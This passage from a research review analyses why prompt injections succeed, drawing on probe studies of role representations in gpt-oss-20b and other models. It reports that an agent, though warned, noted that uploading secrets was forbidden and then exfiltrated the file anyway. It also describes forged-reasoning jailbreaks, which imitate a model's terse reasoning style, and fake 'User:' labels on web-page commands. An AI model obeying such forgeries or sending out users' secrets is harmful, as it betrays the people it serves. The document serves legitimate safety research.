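Untagged text at the very beginning scored close to 100% Systemness, and the score declined almost steadily with position. The system tag didn't noticeably raise it, as the real system prompt at token 100 scored about 5%, much like the untagged text just before it. When the researchers put the system prompt in its usual place at the start, Systemness still fell quickly as the text went on. They infer that position and tag both affect the same role representation, and that position has the stronger effect. On this view, exchanging system and user text changes little because the model's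 internal representation of role doesn't reflect the exchange.

The probe can't have learned to link early tokens with the system role from its training passages, but its direction may still reflect a token's position as well as its tag, just as it may reflect style. The probe also has to assign some role to a stray sentence at the start of an untagged input, and gpt-oss-20b normally receives system text in that position.

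The system prompt's low score at token 100 may partly reflect its unusual position, since system prompts normally come at the start. The comparison with neighbouring text is also weaker than it could be, because that text consists of different words. A stricter control would insert the same system prompt at token 100 without its tags, so that any difference between the two versions came from the tags alone. The experiment covers one model, and Ye and colleagues say that training for system prompts varies a great deal between models.

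They count position among the forgeable signals that models use to infer roles. This fits Systemness poorly, because in an ordinary deployment the provider's software puts the system prompt first, and neither a user nor a web page can put text before it. The position result does predict other practical risks, each of which would be easy to test. If the decline continues through a long system prompt, an operator's later rules would register as much less system-like than the opening lines. A system message that arrives in the middle of a conversation might have very little Systemness, and a user's first message could gain some if the system prompt is short or absent.

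### Forecasting which instruction wins

Ye and colleagues also tested whether the scores could predict when a model would fail to prioritize system instructions over user instructions, even with no forged role text. They built 160 cases from the prompts of Geng and colleagues, each with conflicting demands in the system and user messages. Before gpt-oss-20b wrote its reply, they collected its hidden states and calculated the ratio of Systemness to Userness. A logistic regression on that ratio predicted whether the user's demand would override the system's.

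| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ratio of Systemness to Userness | 0.74 |
| Average size of the hidden states | 0.60 |
| Number of tokens | 0.59 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.52 |

The forecast is clearly better than guessing. If the 160 outcomes divided about evenly, the margin of error on 0.74 would be around 0.08, which leaves it above the two simple baselines. The role probes needed no training on data about such failures, but the regression was fitted to the outcomes, so Ye and colleagues' emphasis that the forecast needed no such training is right only about the probes. With only one predictor, fitting can inflate the result only slightly, since it determines little more than which end of the scale counts as a failure.

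The baselines leave out the most obvious alternative predictor, the content of the two demands. Geng and colleagues found a preference for lower case, so knowing only which demand was in the user message might be enough to predict many outcomes without any hidden states. The role scores would be more convincing if they improved on a baseline of that kind, like the one Balp-Straffon and colleagues used. Some demands may also sound more like an operator's rule than others, in which case the ratio could reflect the demand's wording as well as its role.

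Zeng offers a competing explanation for why system instructions lose to user instructions. He concludes from his work on Llama-3.1-8B that the model detects conflicts between the two but has no stable rule for prioritizing the system. When he steered the model's hidden states, it followed instructions more often, whether they came from the system or the user. The model detected conflicts built on social cues less clearly, but it consistently resolved them in favour of the socially dominant party.

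Zeng attributes the failures to how the model weighs demands after perception, while Ye and colleagues attribute them to perception itself. The two studies used different models, and an AUROC of 0.74 is low enough that both accounts could be true. To separate them, researchers could select the cases in which the system message scores high on Systemness and the user message scores high on Userness. If the model still often followed the user's demand in those cases, misperception as the probes measure it couldn't explain the failures, and a missing rule would be the better explanation.

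## Injected text during attacks: role scores and success rates

The retagging experiments contain no attack, so they can't show whether a model obeys text that scores high for a trusted role. Ye and colleagues tested this in two studies. In one, they gave models forged reasoning, then reworded it so that it no longer sounded like reasoning. In the other, they kept a command fixed and changed the source given for it in the surrounding text. In both studies, they computed role scores from the input alone and compared them with whether the attack worked.

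### Forged reasoning in a user message

The attack in the first study adds a paragraph of invented reasoning to a harmful request. The paragraph is written in the style of the target model's reasoning and ends with the conclusion that the request is allowed. The request and the paragraph arrive in a single user message, so under the instruction hierarchy the paragraph has only a user's authority. If the model mistook the paragraph for its own reasoning, however, it would treat the request as already approved.

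Ye and colleagues tested forged reasoning on the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak benchmark. Another language model wrote the forged reasoning and judged the replies, counting a success only when a reply gave the harmful information. Without forged reasoning, the requests alone and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time. With it, success exceeded 80% for gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini, and ranged from 17% to 52% for three sizes of GPT-5. The average over these six OpenAI models was about 60%. The attack also worked on models from other developers, with success rates of 92% for GLM-4.6, 84% for Kimi-K2-Instruct and 74% for Minimax-M2.

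To test whether the forged paragraphs worked because their arguments were persuasive, the researchers replaced the arguments with absurd ones, in which an irrelevant fact such as the time of day made the request acceptable. The attacks succeeded 60% of the time on average, compared with 63% for the plausible arguments. A model that weighed the argument as a stranger's claim should have complied much less often with the absurd version. But the models might also comply with any text that firmly states that a policy permits the request, regardless of who they think wrote it.

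### The same argument in plain style

Rewording the forged paragraphs helps to rule this out. Ye and colleagues had the auxiliary model rewrite each one in ordinary prose while keeping its content, including the claim that the request was allowed. Success fell in every model, and the average fell from 61% to 10%, a much larger drop than the three points from making the argument absurd.

The role scores changed too. At the middle layer of gpt-oss-20b, the forged reasoning averaged 79% CoTness and 3% Userness, although it was inside user tags. The plain version, in the same tags, averaged 29% CoTness and 63% Userness. The ratio of CoTness to Userness used earlier fell from about 25 to about 0.5.

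The reworded text still had a CoTness of 29%, whereas the harmful question scored close to 0% in the example that the researchers plot in detail. The rewording therefore seems to preserve some of what the probe responds to, perhaps because a paragraph that checks a request against a policy resembles reasoning in its content as well as its style.

The forged reasoning also scored higher than the model's genuine reasoning, which averaged 68%. Ye and colleagues suggest that the forgeries contain the typical features of reasoning at a higher density. Next-token prediction may also blur the role signal in genuine reasoning. Genuine reasoning averaged 85% in the gardening chat, and this 17-point difference between settings is larger than the gap between forged and genuine reasoning here. The gap therefore doesn't show that forged reasoning is more convincing to the model than its own. An attacker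 only needs forged reasoning to score within the range of genuine reasoning.

Ye and colleagues removed one kind of feature at a time from the forgeries and measured the effect on gpt-oss-20b. Sentence structure mattered most. The model's reasoning is terse and fragmentary, and rewriting the forgeries in full sentences cut CoTness from 79% to 42% and attack success from 61% to 26%. Vocabulary came second, and replacing a single characteristic phrase lowered CoTness to 65% and success to 42%. Changing the pronouns made little difference to either number. Across all the edits, when CoTness was lower, success was equal or lower.

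Some of the published numbers don't agree. The fully reworded text has a CoTness of 20% in this breakdown but 29% elsewhere, and the unedited attack succeeds against gpt-oss-20b 61% of the time here but more than 80% of the time in the main experiment. The breakdown's success rates before and after full rewording, 61% and 10%, match the six-model averages. The ranking of the features is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

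Besides style, rewording may also change a paragraph's length, how much it repeats itself or how decisively it states its conclusion. In a reply to Mogford, one of the study's authors accepted that the rewording changes many things at once, which makes other explanations hard to exclude. The experiment shows that the way an argument is written largely determines whether these models act on it, but not that the change in role score is the reason.

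### How the score builds up along the passage

CoTness changes within each forged passage, which the averages don't show. It starts low and climbs quickly until it matches or exceeds the level of genuine reasoning. In the plain version, it rises less and stays below that level. Ye and colleagues suggest that very long jailbreaks may work by the same gradual build-up, but they haven't tested this.

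If the model infers the role from style, the score should rise gradually. The first token of the forged passage follows an ordinary user request, so its hidden state contains little evidence of reasoning. Each later token has more reasoning-like text before it. Genuine reasoning had a steady high score in runs without an attack. It directly follows a real reasoning tag, so the tag may contribute most to the score at the start of a passage, when there is little text to show the style. Comparing scores for the first few tokens of genuine reasoning with and without the tag would test this.

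Because CoTness rises over the course of a forgery, a short forgery would have a lower average than a much longer one that was equally well written, since the low-scoring early tokens would make up more of it. Researchers comparing passages of different lengths would need to compare scores at the same distance from the start, or at the end.

### Success rates over 626 attempts

Ye and colleagues tested whether CoTness predicts which attempts succeed. They pooled the 313 forgeries with the 313 plain versions, sorted all 626 by the CoTness of the injected text and divided them into groups of equal size. The success rate rose almost steadily from 9% in the lowest-scoring group to 90% in the highest.

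They call this a dose-response relationship, a term from medicine for an effect that grows with the amount of a drug. But the curve could look like this even if CoTness did not predict success among texts of the same style. Suppose every plain version has a 10% chance of success and every forgery an 85% chance, regardless of its score. The lowest-scoring group would contain only plain versions and the highest only forgeries, so their success rates would be about 10% and 85%. The groups in between would contain both, with more forgeries at higher scores, so success would rise smoothly with the score.

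How much the score adds beyond this depends on which of the conflicting success rates is right. If forgeries succeed against gpt-oss-20b more than 80% of the time, the top-scoring group's 90% is only slightly above average. If they succeed 61% of the time, the group is well above average, and CoTness must be higher for more effective forgeries.

Mogford's replication supports the less favourable reading, because the probe's ability to predict success collapsed once he held style fixed. He used only 16 harmful questions, so he could have missed a modest relationship. However, the author who replied to him also described prediction within one style as ineffective, explaining that the comparison is messy and CoTness must vary widely before a relationship shows. The 626 attempts therefore show that rewording that greatly lowers CoTness also greatly lowers success, but they are weak evidence that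 a forgery with 85% CoTness is more dangerous than a similar one with 75%.

### Forged reasoning in a web page

The attack also works through the tool role. Ye and colleagues gave an agent access to a command line and a workspace containing a file of secrets, then asked it to summarise a Wikipedia page. The page contained a hidden command to send that file to an outside server. They tested each model on 100 pages with the command alone and on the same 100 with forged reasoning added after it. A judge model counted any attempt to send the file as a success.

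The command alone succeeded in at most 2% of runs for every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded in 26%. With forged reasoning, success rose to 56–70% for all the models. In one published transcript, the user had warned the agent about malicious commands in the page. The agent first noted in its reasoning that uploading secrets was not allowed, but then sent the file.

In the 100 attacks with forged reasoning, the reasoning averaged 84% CoTness and 11% Toolness, while the command averaged 51% Userness and 33% Toolness. Tool was the correct role for both, so the probe assigned the forged reasoning to the wrong role much more firmly than it did the command.

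In these models, a token's hidden state isn't affected by later tokens, so forged reasoning placed after a command can't change the command's Userness. Yet adding that reasoning to the page raised the attack success rate against gpt-oss-20b from 26% to at least 56%. The command's Userness therefore can't account for the increase, which fits the view of Ye and colleagues that the forged reasoning makes a separate contribution. But they overstate the case when they call the double misclassification essential, because about a quarter of the attacks on this model succeeded without forged reasoning.

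These scores are averages over all 100 attacks, including those that failed. They show that the probe assigned the injected text to trusted roles, but not whether failed attacks scored lower than successful ones.

### One command with 212 claimed sources

The second study compares role scores with success rates for injected commands. Ye and colleagues kept the command word for word and varied the text around it, which avoids the main weakness of the rewording experiment. They didn't reword the command because users have no common style to remove from it, and because rewording could change whether a model recognises it as a known attack.

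Of the 212 framings, 73 claim a source for the command in a plain statement, 42 copy the message formats of 14 other models, 67 are small variations on such formats, and 30 are controls that give no role. The claimed source might be the user, the assistant or a tool, depending on the framing, but the true source was always a web page that the agent had opened.

The researchers placed the framings in ten Wikipedia articles and drew 1,000 random combinations of framing and article, with repeats, for an average of fewer than five runs per framing. They ran each combination on gpt-oss-20b and measured Userness over the command's tokens only, excluding the framing and the rest of the page. Any difference in score therefore came from how the model represented the same words in different surroundings.

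Framings that labeled the command as coming from the user made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5% by Userness. Those that labeled it as tool output mostly scored low. Falsely attributing the command to the user in ordinary text therefore moved its hidden states in the same direction as a real user tag does.

The attacks' success rate rose almost steadily with Userness, from 2% in the lowest group to 70% in the highest. Because the command never changed, a learned refusal of that type of request can't explain the difference by itself. A model might still have learned to distrust particular framings, such as an imitation of another model's message format. The study's author told Mogford that he considers this experiment cleaner than the one on forged reasoning, and the fixed command supports his view.

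No score computed from the input could have predicted every outcome in this experiment, because the model samples its replies randomly. The same framing in the same article gets the same score each time, but it can succeed in one run and fail in the next.

### Separating Userness from the claimed source

Framings that name the user could be more effective for a reason unrelated to Userness. A model might correctly represent a statement about the user's wishes as part of a web page, believe the statement, and comply for that reason. To allow for this, Ye and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that uses both the command's Userness and the claimed source to predict success:

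ln(p / (1 − p)) = −2.16 + 6.01 U + 0.84 (user) − 0.64 (tool).

p is the chance that the attack succeeds, and U is the command's Userness on a scale from 0 to 1. "(user)" equals 1 if the framing presents the user as the source and 0 otherwise, and "(tool)" is defined the same way for a tool. When both are 0, the framing presents the assistant as the source. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, so each term on the right multiplies those odds by a fixed factor.

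For a framing that claims a tool as its source, with a Userness of 0.1, the right side is

−2.16 + 0.60 − 0.64 = −2.20,

which gives p = 1 / (1 + e^2.20), or about 10%. With the same claimed source and a Userness of 0.5, it is

−2.16 + 3.01 − 0.64 = 0.21,

and p is about 55%. The increase of 0.4 in Userness multiplies the odds by about 11.

The coefficient of 6.01 is statistically significant but imprecise, with a standard error of 1.30 and a 95% confidence interval of about 3.5 to 8.6. If the first prediction stays at 10%, the second ranges from about 31% to 77% across that interval. The researchers grouped runs that shared a framing when calculating the standard errors, since a persuasive framing tends to succeed repeatedly. Treating the 1,000 runs as independent would have overstated the certainty of the result.

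Even with this range, the prediction at 0.5 is an extrapolation. Framings that claimed a tool as their source clustered at low Userness, so the study offers little or no direct evidence about one at 0.5. The prediction depends on the formula's assumption that Userness has the same effect whatever the claimed source. Under the formula, success reaches the top group's 70% at a Userness of about 0.36 if the framing names the user and about 0.50 if it names the assistant. A tool framing at 0.5 would therefore probably have a Userness as high as that of the most user-like framings in the study.

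The formula also fits imperfectly at the low end. Its lowest possible prediction, for a tool framing with a Userness of zero, is about 6%, but the lowest group succeeded only 2% of the time. Chance could explain the difference if the group was small. All the coefficients could change with another command, another model, or a probe that used a different list of roles.

In the regression, claiming that the text comes from the user instead of a tool raises the log-odds by 1.48 at the same Userness, as much as an extra 25 points of Userness would. The probe may capture only part of how the model represents the source, or the claim may affect compliance in some other way. The size of this effect is uncertain because both coefficients for the claimed source are close to the usual threshold for significance (p = .025 and .043).

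Userness still predicts success among framings that make the same claim. Ye and colleagues found this for the framings that name the user, which otherwise differed in things like format and spacing. In the forged-reasoning study, by contrast, the prediction failed once style was held constant.

### What the prediction supports

The model computes the command's hidden states before it writes a reply, so its compliance can't have caused the score. Something else could still have caused both the score and the compliance, and researchers disagree about whether the role representation itself makes the model comply. The regression rules out one simple alternative, that Userness only reflects which source the framing names.

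A score that predicts which attacks succeed may still be poor at telling attacks from harmless text, because harmless pages can also contain user-like passages. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* adapted the role probe to detection and reported AUROCs from 0.63 to 0.82.

In a lay summary for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Ye and colleagues state that prompt injections in general succeed when a model misattributes the source of text. Their attack studies support a narrower claim. In gpt-oss-20b, an injected command is more likely to succeed when its hidden states look more like those of user text, and forged reasoning loses most of its effect when rewording makes it look less like reasoning. The CounterSteer results showed that this pattern can hold even when injected text doesn't look more like user text than tool text.

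### Closed models

All the role scores in these two attack studies come from gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model. OpenAI hasn't released the weights of o4-mini or GPT-5, so outside researchers can measure how often an attack succeeds on them but can't read their hidden states. On these models, as on gpt-oss-20b, forged reasoning raised success, absurd arguments worked about as well as plausible ones, and plain wording removed most of the effect. Role confusion predicts this pattern, but a model that represented the source correctly and had learned to defer to anything written like reasoning would behave the same way.

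The differences between models are just as hard to interpret. Forged reasoning succeeded less often against GPT-5 than against gpt-oss-20b. GPT-5 may separate forged reasoning from its own more clearly, or it may separate them no better but have better safeguards later on. OpenAI had given GPT-5 additional safety training, which could lower the success rate without changing how the model represents roles.

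These results are for models from late 2025. Ye and colleagues reported in June 2026 that the leading closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning. The researchers think these models have learned to discount text that doesn't sound like their own reasoning, without learning to use the tag. If so, an attacker might still succeed with a better imitation. They also worry that a model trained this way would discount its real reasoning, which would make that reasoning a less reliable explanation of what the model does.

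Developers could check this by running role probes on their own models. If forged reasoning now has low CoTness even when its style closely matches the model's, training has improved the separation between roles. If CoTness is still high but the model refuses anyway, the role confusion remains and the refusal depends on something else.

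## Does the role a model assigns cause it to obey?

Userness predicted which injected commands gpt-oss-20b would carry out, but a score can predict compliance without helping to cause it. Ye and colleagues make the stronger claim that a surface cue, such as reasoning-like style or a "User:" label, changes the role the model assigns to a passage, which in turn changes whether the model complies. If they are right, correcting the role would stop the attack, but if the role score only accompanies the real cause, the model would still obey after the correction.

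### What the chain requires

Researchers can change the cue, but they have no established way to set the internal role directly. They have to infer the role's effect from what happens when the cue changes. That inference is valid only if the cue doesn't affect compliance in any other way.

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a pill lowers blood pressure. It can't force anyone to take the pill, so it sends a reminder letter to half its patients, chosen at random. The letter raises the share who take the pill from 20% to 60%, and average blood pressure ends up 4 points lower in that half than in the other. If the letter worked only through the pill, the extra 40% of patients account for the whole drop, and the pill lowers their blood pressure by 4 / 0.4 = 10 points on average. But if the letter also advised patients to eat less salt, and eating less salt accounts for 2 of the 4 points,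 the pill's effect is only 5 points. If it accounts for all 4, the pill does nothing. Choosing the patients at random doesn't separate the two effects, because the same patients got both the reminder and the advice.

Economists call the letter an instrument, and the exclusion restriction requires it to affect blood pressure only through the pill. In the injection studies, the label corresponds to the letter, the internal role to the pill, and compliance to blood pressure. A "User:" label could violate the restriction, for example, by making the command look more like an instruction, whoever wrote it. The model might also recognise the label as part of a web page and still act on what it claims. In the regression on 1,000 injection attempts, the claimed source still mattered at equal Userness, so the label may affect compliance through something other than the internal role.

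Forged reasoning might also work because the model defers to the policy it cites, even though it knows the user wrote the paragraph. *A mechanistic explanation of prompt injection* reports a quick test of this in its discussion. The researchers added a system prompt that warned three models to look out for fabricated user messages, especially forged reasoning, and repeated the attack on another set of harmful requests. The success rate stayed at 96% for gpt-oss-20b, and fell from 97% to 92% for gpt-oss-120b and from 88% to 83% for o4-mini. The models often mentioned the warning in their reasoning but still failed to recognise the forgery. A model that had correctly attributed the paragraph to the user should have been able to apply the warning, so the result favours misattribution. But this evidence is behavioural, and a model can fail to act on a warning for other reasons.

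### Mogford's replication

Mogford argued that the published results are equally consistent with style causing both the role score and compliance. He compared the probe to a thermometer, which measures a fever accurately but can't cure it.

Mogford first repeated the main experiments on gpt-oss-20b and found slightly larger effects in the same direction. With his 16 harmful questions, forged reasoning succeeded 75% of the time and the plain rewording 25%, compared with averages of 61% and 10% for the six models that Ye and colleagues tested. Because the sample is small, the 75% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 50% to 90%. Mogford also notes that part of the difference in CoTness between his two versions came from how he had built the forgeries. As mentioned earlier, CoTness did not predict success within one style. This is evidence against the chain, but weak evidence with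 so few questions.

Mogford then tried steering, which changes the hidden states while keeping the text fixed. He added multiples of the probe's reasoning direction, both at the point where the probe reads and in the hidden states that pass on to later layers. Plain paragraphs steered to a CoTness of about 93% still succeeded only 25% of the time, while forged paragraphs at the same score succeeded 75% of the time. Adding the probe's user direction changed CoTness but not the behaviour, and adding a random direction changed neither. These results suggested that the role score did not influence compliance.

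But a null result is informative only if steering could have changed the behaviour, so Mogford ran a positive control. He computed the difference between the hidden states of successful attacks and those of refused ones, which should be about the best available direction for producing compliance. Steering the plain versions strongly along this direction should have raised their success rate, but it fell from 25% to 19%. Steering the forgeries the opposite way lowered theirs only from 75% to 62%. With 16 questions, the first change amounts to one answer and the second to two. Since even this direction had so little effect, the failure of the reasoning direction was uninformative, and Mogford withdrew his claim that CoTness plays no causal role.

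He next tried activation patching, which replaces hidden states from one run with those from another. For each question, he copied the plain paragraph's hidden states over the forged paragraph's at layers 8, 12 and 16. Success fell from 75% to 25% and the replies stayed coherent, so this time the method could clearly change behaviour.

To test whether role was responsible, he needed to copy only the part of the difference that the role probe reads. Most of the difference lay elsewhere, so this part was too small to have an effect by itself. He therefore amplified it and compared it with a random four-dimensional part amplified to the same size. The two stopped the attack about equally often (p = 0.6), and a random change as large as the full patch stopped it as often as the patch itself. The patch may have worked merely by disrupting a state that the attack depended on.

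These comparisons can't show that the role part is no better than a random one. In an exact paired test on 16 questions, the role patch would have to stop at least six attacks that the random patch didn't to reach the usual 5% threshold, even if the random patch stopped none that the role patch missed. Mogford also patched in the direction where noise is most likely to produce the same result, because many kinds of damage could break an attack. Noise is much less likely to make a model carry out a request it would otherwise refuse, so copying the forged paragraph's hidden states into the plain run would be a more informative test.

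Yu and colleagues ran a comparison of that kind in AgentDojo, a test environment for agents that read untrusted content. They paired runs in which the agent obeyed an injected command with runs in which it resisted. When they copied the obedient run's hidden state into the resistant run at layer 20, the attack succeeded 65.4% of the time, compared with 5.6% for a random direction and 6.1% for a random hidden state. Patching can therefore pass the control that Mogford's patching failed. But the copied state contained every difference between the two runs, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of role either.

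*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) also can't show whether a model resists because it recognises the source of the text. The researchers take a run in which the model complied and replace the hidden state at the last prompt token with the average state from runs in which it resisted. They run controls to check that the effect doesn't come merely from disrupting the model. This method can locate the layers where a change of state stops compliance.

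### Charles Ye's reply

Charles Ye, the first author of the original study, replied to Mogford under the username charlescye. He called the probe's directions downstream measurements and said that his team had obtained some promising steering results, but that they weren't robust. He also said that the study claims role confusion causes injection, and that this claim doesn't require the probe's direction to be the cause.

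On this view, Mogford's steering could not have refuted the claim even if the positive control had worked. Mogford says something similar in his caveats, where he notes that steering along the probe's direction could at most show that this particular axis has no effect. By the same reasoning, steering could not confirm the claim either, so the case for it has to rest on experiments that change the cue.

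Ye compares the study's design to an instrumental-variables analysis, with the framing of the command as the instrument. He relies mainly on the fixed-command experiment and argues by elimination. Userness correlates with compliance and comes before it, so either role confusion causes compliance or some third factor causes both userness and compliance. He says such a factor would have to vary with real role tags when the text stays the same, respond to false claims about the source, and influence compliance. He concludes that any realistic factor that meets these conditions is role identity or part of it.

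A representation of "this is an instruction to carry out" could meet all of them. A real user tag may strengthen it, since user text carries authority, and a false "User:" label may do the same. The representation would also directly affect compliance. Ye could reasonably call it a component of role, because the original study defines roles partly by how much authority they carry. That definition makes his argument much stronger but the conclusion less interesting, since it then means that models obey text they represent as something to obey. It doesn't show whether they do so because they have mistaken a web page for the user.

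### Steering between declared roles

In July 2026, participants in CAMBRIA, a programme hosted by the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, got steering to work in the follow-up experiment on gpt-oss-20b described earlier. Instead of forged reasoning, they used a Wikipedia article containing a command to send out a private file. The user and tool labels were ordinary text on the page, taken from other models' chat formats.

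They recorded the hidden states of the command's own tokens at layer 11, averaged them under each label, and subtracted:

v = mean(h_user) − mean(h_tool).

They then added this vector to the tool-labelled command, scaled to the size of the hidden states:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The strength α is relative to the hidden state's length, so α = 0.5 adds a vector half as long as the hidden state. As measured by a role probe at layer 14, an α below 0.5 was enough to bring Userness close to 100%, and the same was true of Toolness in the reverse direction.

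Attack success rose steadily with steering strength, to the nearly 80% mentioned earlier. Steering towards the tool role reduced it to nearly 0. The participants ran 50 attempts at each strength, so the margin of error on the 80% is roughly 11 points. As a control, they steered with random vectors, but ran only 20 attempts at each strength. Even if none of the 20 succeeded, the true rate could be as high as about 14%, which is still far below 80%.

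Disruption is a poor explanation for the rise, because the agent had to find the file and upload it over several steps. The fall in the reverse direction is weaker evidence, since disruption could also stop an attack. Changing the command's own hidden states was enough to raise the attack's success, even though the page still labelled the command as tool output. The agent therefore didn't have to read and believe a claim that the user had written the command.

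The experiment doesn't establish which part of that change mattered, because the vector contains everything that differed, on average, between the two versions. The user label may have added "the user said this", "obey this", or some feature of the other model's chat format. The probe's reading can't distinguish between these possibilities, and the participants themselves expected a high Userness three layers after the edit. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) shows that the concern is realistic. Vectors meant to change other behaviours raised attack success by up to 57% or lowered it by up to 50%. The study attributes this to their overlap with the part of the representation that governs refusal.

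The vector also came from the one command used in the attack, on one model, so it may not work for other commands. Steering pushed the command's Userness score almost to 100%, but the average was 51% in the attacks that combined a command with forged reasoning. Success at that extreme therefore doesn't show how much of an ordinary attack's success comes from the same change. Adding v at its original length could provide an estimate, because it would reproduce the average difference that the labels make.

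Nobody has yet found a comparable vector for reasoning style. The CAMBRIA participants didn't expect one made from reasoning tags to do much, since style affects CoTness more than the tags do. A vector made from forged and plain paragraphs would also contain everything else that rewording changes. Five people had told the original researchers that steering didn't work, and all five had tried it only on forged reasoning. The causal evidence is therefore weakest for the attack that the original study used to introduce role confusion.

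### Separating the speaker from the authority

Other experiments by Yu and colleagues offer a way to take such a vector apart. In Qwen-2.5-7B, they subtracted the average hidden state for commands to summarise from the average for commands to execute, and called the result the role direction. They then took 100 separate pairs of prompts, one asking about the weather and the other asking for a sum. At the last token of the sum prompt, they replaced only the part of the hidden state along the role direction:

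h′ = h + P(h_weather − h),

where P keeps the part of a vector along that direction and discards the rest. At layers 18 to 22, this patch made the model choose the weather tool in 82–98% of pairs. Replacing everything except that part did so in only 4–7%. At layers 8 to 16, the role patch never changed the choice, although probes could already read the role there. A role direction may therefore have no effect at one layer and a large effect at a later one.

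Both prompts are ordinary user requests, so they have the same role. If moving along the role direction turns a calculator call into a weather call, the direction must encode more than role. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the two prompts require different tools, and that the patch tests sensitivity to the direction rather than a change of role alone.

They also used a direction of this kind against malicious instructions. In a test with six tools, they pushed hidden states at layer 24 away from the "execute" side. The model's use of malicious arguments fell from 88.2% to 12.4%, while its accuracy on harmless ones fell only from 92.5% to 91.2%, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the result. This is good evidence that a representation of "execute this" affects compliance. It doesn't test whether the represented speaker also has an effect, because the pairs that define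 the role direction differ in whether to act on a command, not in who wrote it.

To test the speaker separately, researchers could take a vector s from neutral text in real user tags and real tool tags, and a vector o from commands to execute and commands to summarise, all written by the user. Both would have to come from the same model and layer. With o scaled to length one,

s′ = s − (s·o)o

is the part of s that doesn't also point along o. They would add s′, o and random vectors of matching size to new injected commands, at strengths no greater than the differences that occur naturally. If s′ raised success more than the random vectors did, representing the user as the speaker would itself promote obedience. If only o did, the confusion about the speaker would be a bystander.

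They would also need to check that s′ changes which source the model attributes the command to, for example by asking it who wrote the command. Without that check, a failure of s′ to raise compliance would be as hard to interpret as Mogford's steering. If almost nothing remained after the subtraction, the model might not represent speaker and authority separately, and Ye's broad definition of role would fit it well.

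A further experiment would test the exclusion restriction directly, by changing the label while holding the role part of the command's hidden states fixed. Researchers would patch that part from a run with the other label and leave the rest alone. The two accounts make opposite predictions for the mismatched cases:

| Label on the command | Role part of its hidden states | Success if the label works only through role | Success if it works only by another path |
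|---|---|---|---|
| User | From the user-labelled run | High | High |
| User | From the tool-labelled run | Low | High |
| Tool | From the user-labelled run | High | Low |
| Tool | From the tool-labelled run | Low | Low |

The label may well work in both ways. If so, the mismatched cases would fall between high and low, and where they fall would show roughly how much of the label's effect depends on the role.

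## The model's own text and text placed in its turn

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested how much role tags affect a model by moving mistakes from one tag to another and checking whether the model handled them differently. Models often overlook an error in their own reasoning that they would catch in someone else's text, and the researchers suspected that the role label was responsible.

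### One wrong step in several roles

Chen and colleagues let a model start on a problem, then planted a wrong step in its reasoning, such as 5 × 16 = 96. They kept only the problems on which the model continued for two turns without correcting the error. In the baseline condition, they then asked the model to audit its reasoning. In the other conditions, before making the same request, they added an exact copy of the wrong step in a different role, either as a user message, as a calculator's output, or in a block labelled "memory" inside a system message. A reply counted as a correction only if it explicitly identified the planted step as wrong.

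| Model and task | Reasoning only | Copy in user message | Copy in tool result | Copy in system "memory" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| Qwen3-30B, arithmetic | 53% | 50% | 53% | 83% |
| gpt-oss-20b, arithmetic | 77% | 93% | 80% | 93% |

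The study covered nine models in 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each. At least one of the new roles raised the correction rate significantly in 10 of the 12. The exceptions, including gpt-oss-20b, already corrected most errors in the baseline condition.

No new role significantly changed how often the models reached the right final answer. With only the request to audit, Qwen2.5-72B already did so on 77% of the arithmetic problems and Llama-3.3-70B on 70%. The models had often recomputed the result without mentioning the planted error. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models could check the step but did not treat it as a separate claim they could reject.

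In a reversed version of the experiment, the role appeared to affect the answer itself. The researchers took problems that Qwen2.5-72B had solved correctly and planted a false claim. The model adopted the claim in about 83% of cases when it appeared in the reasoning, but in at most 3.3% when it came from an outside role. A one-sentence instruction to treat the memory block as true raised the rate from 3.3% to 70%. The 83% is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, in which the same model usually reached the right answer despite a wrong step in its reasoning. The size of the effect probably depends on details of the prompt.

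### How much of the change comes from the tag

The wrong step appeared twice in every condition except the baseline, so repetition alone might have drawn attention to it. To check this, the researchers repeated the step inside Qwen2.5-72B's reasoning. The correction rate rose only from 17% to 23%, compared with 70% for the memory block.

But the word "memory" is ordinary text inside the system message. When the researchers replaced it with a nonsense word and kept the system role, the rate fell to 30%. With brackets or a plain label around the step and no new role, the rate was 33% to 40%. The system tag therefore added nothing measurable beyond marking off the step, and the word "memory" accounted for most of the gain. Anyone can type that word, so this result is weak evidence of how models treat tags that outsiders can't forge.

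The user message was a cleaner test because it contained only the wrong step. The figure for Qwen2.5-72B was 43% with the user message and 23% with the copy inside the reasoning, a difference of six problems out of 30. The figure for Llama-3.3-70B changed far more, but the researchers didn't run the repetition control on that model.

These results are compatible with the finding that style outweighs the tag in role scores. A line of arithmetic has almost no style to oppose the tag, so even a weak tag could affect the reply. On gpt-oss-20b and a Qwen3-30B model, which Ye and colleagues also tested, moving the step into a user message or tool result made no significant difference. The high baselines left less room for improvement, but the large effects all come from models that Ye and colleagues didn't probe.

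Chen and colleagues looked briefly at Qwen2.5-72B's final layer. The new roles shifted its average representation slightly, but a linear probe could not predict which errors the model would correct. The probe was right 57.3% of the time, the same as always guessing the more common outcome. Like Zeng's probes, it was trained on outcomes, so it does not show whether the model represented the role. Role scores for the wrong step in each condition would be more informative.

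### A word the model didn't choose

Chen and colleagues describe the step as the model's own error, but they planted it themselves. Text that someone else places in the assistant's turn is called a prefill. Its tag correctly names the assistant role, even though the model didn't write the text.

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested how Anthropic's Claude models respond to a prefill. The prompt showed the model a sentence and asked which word came to mind. Lindsey filled in a random word, such as "bread", as the model's answer and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The models typically said it was an accident.

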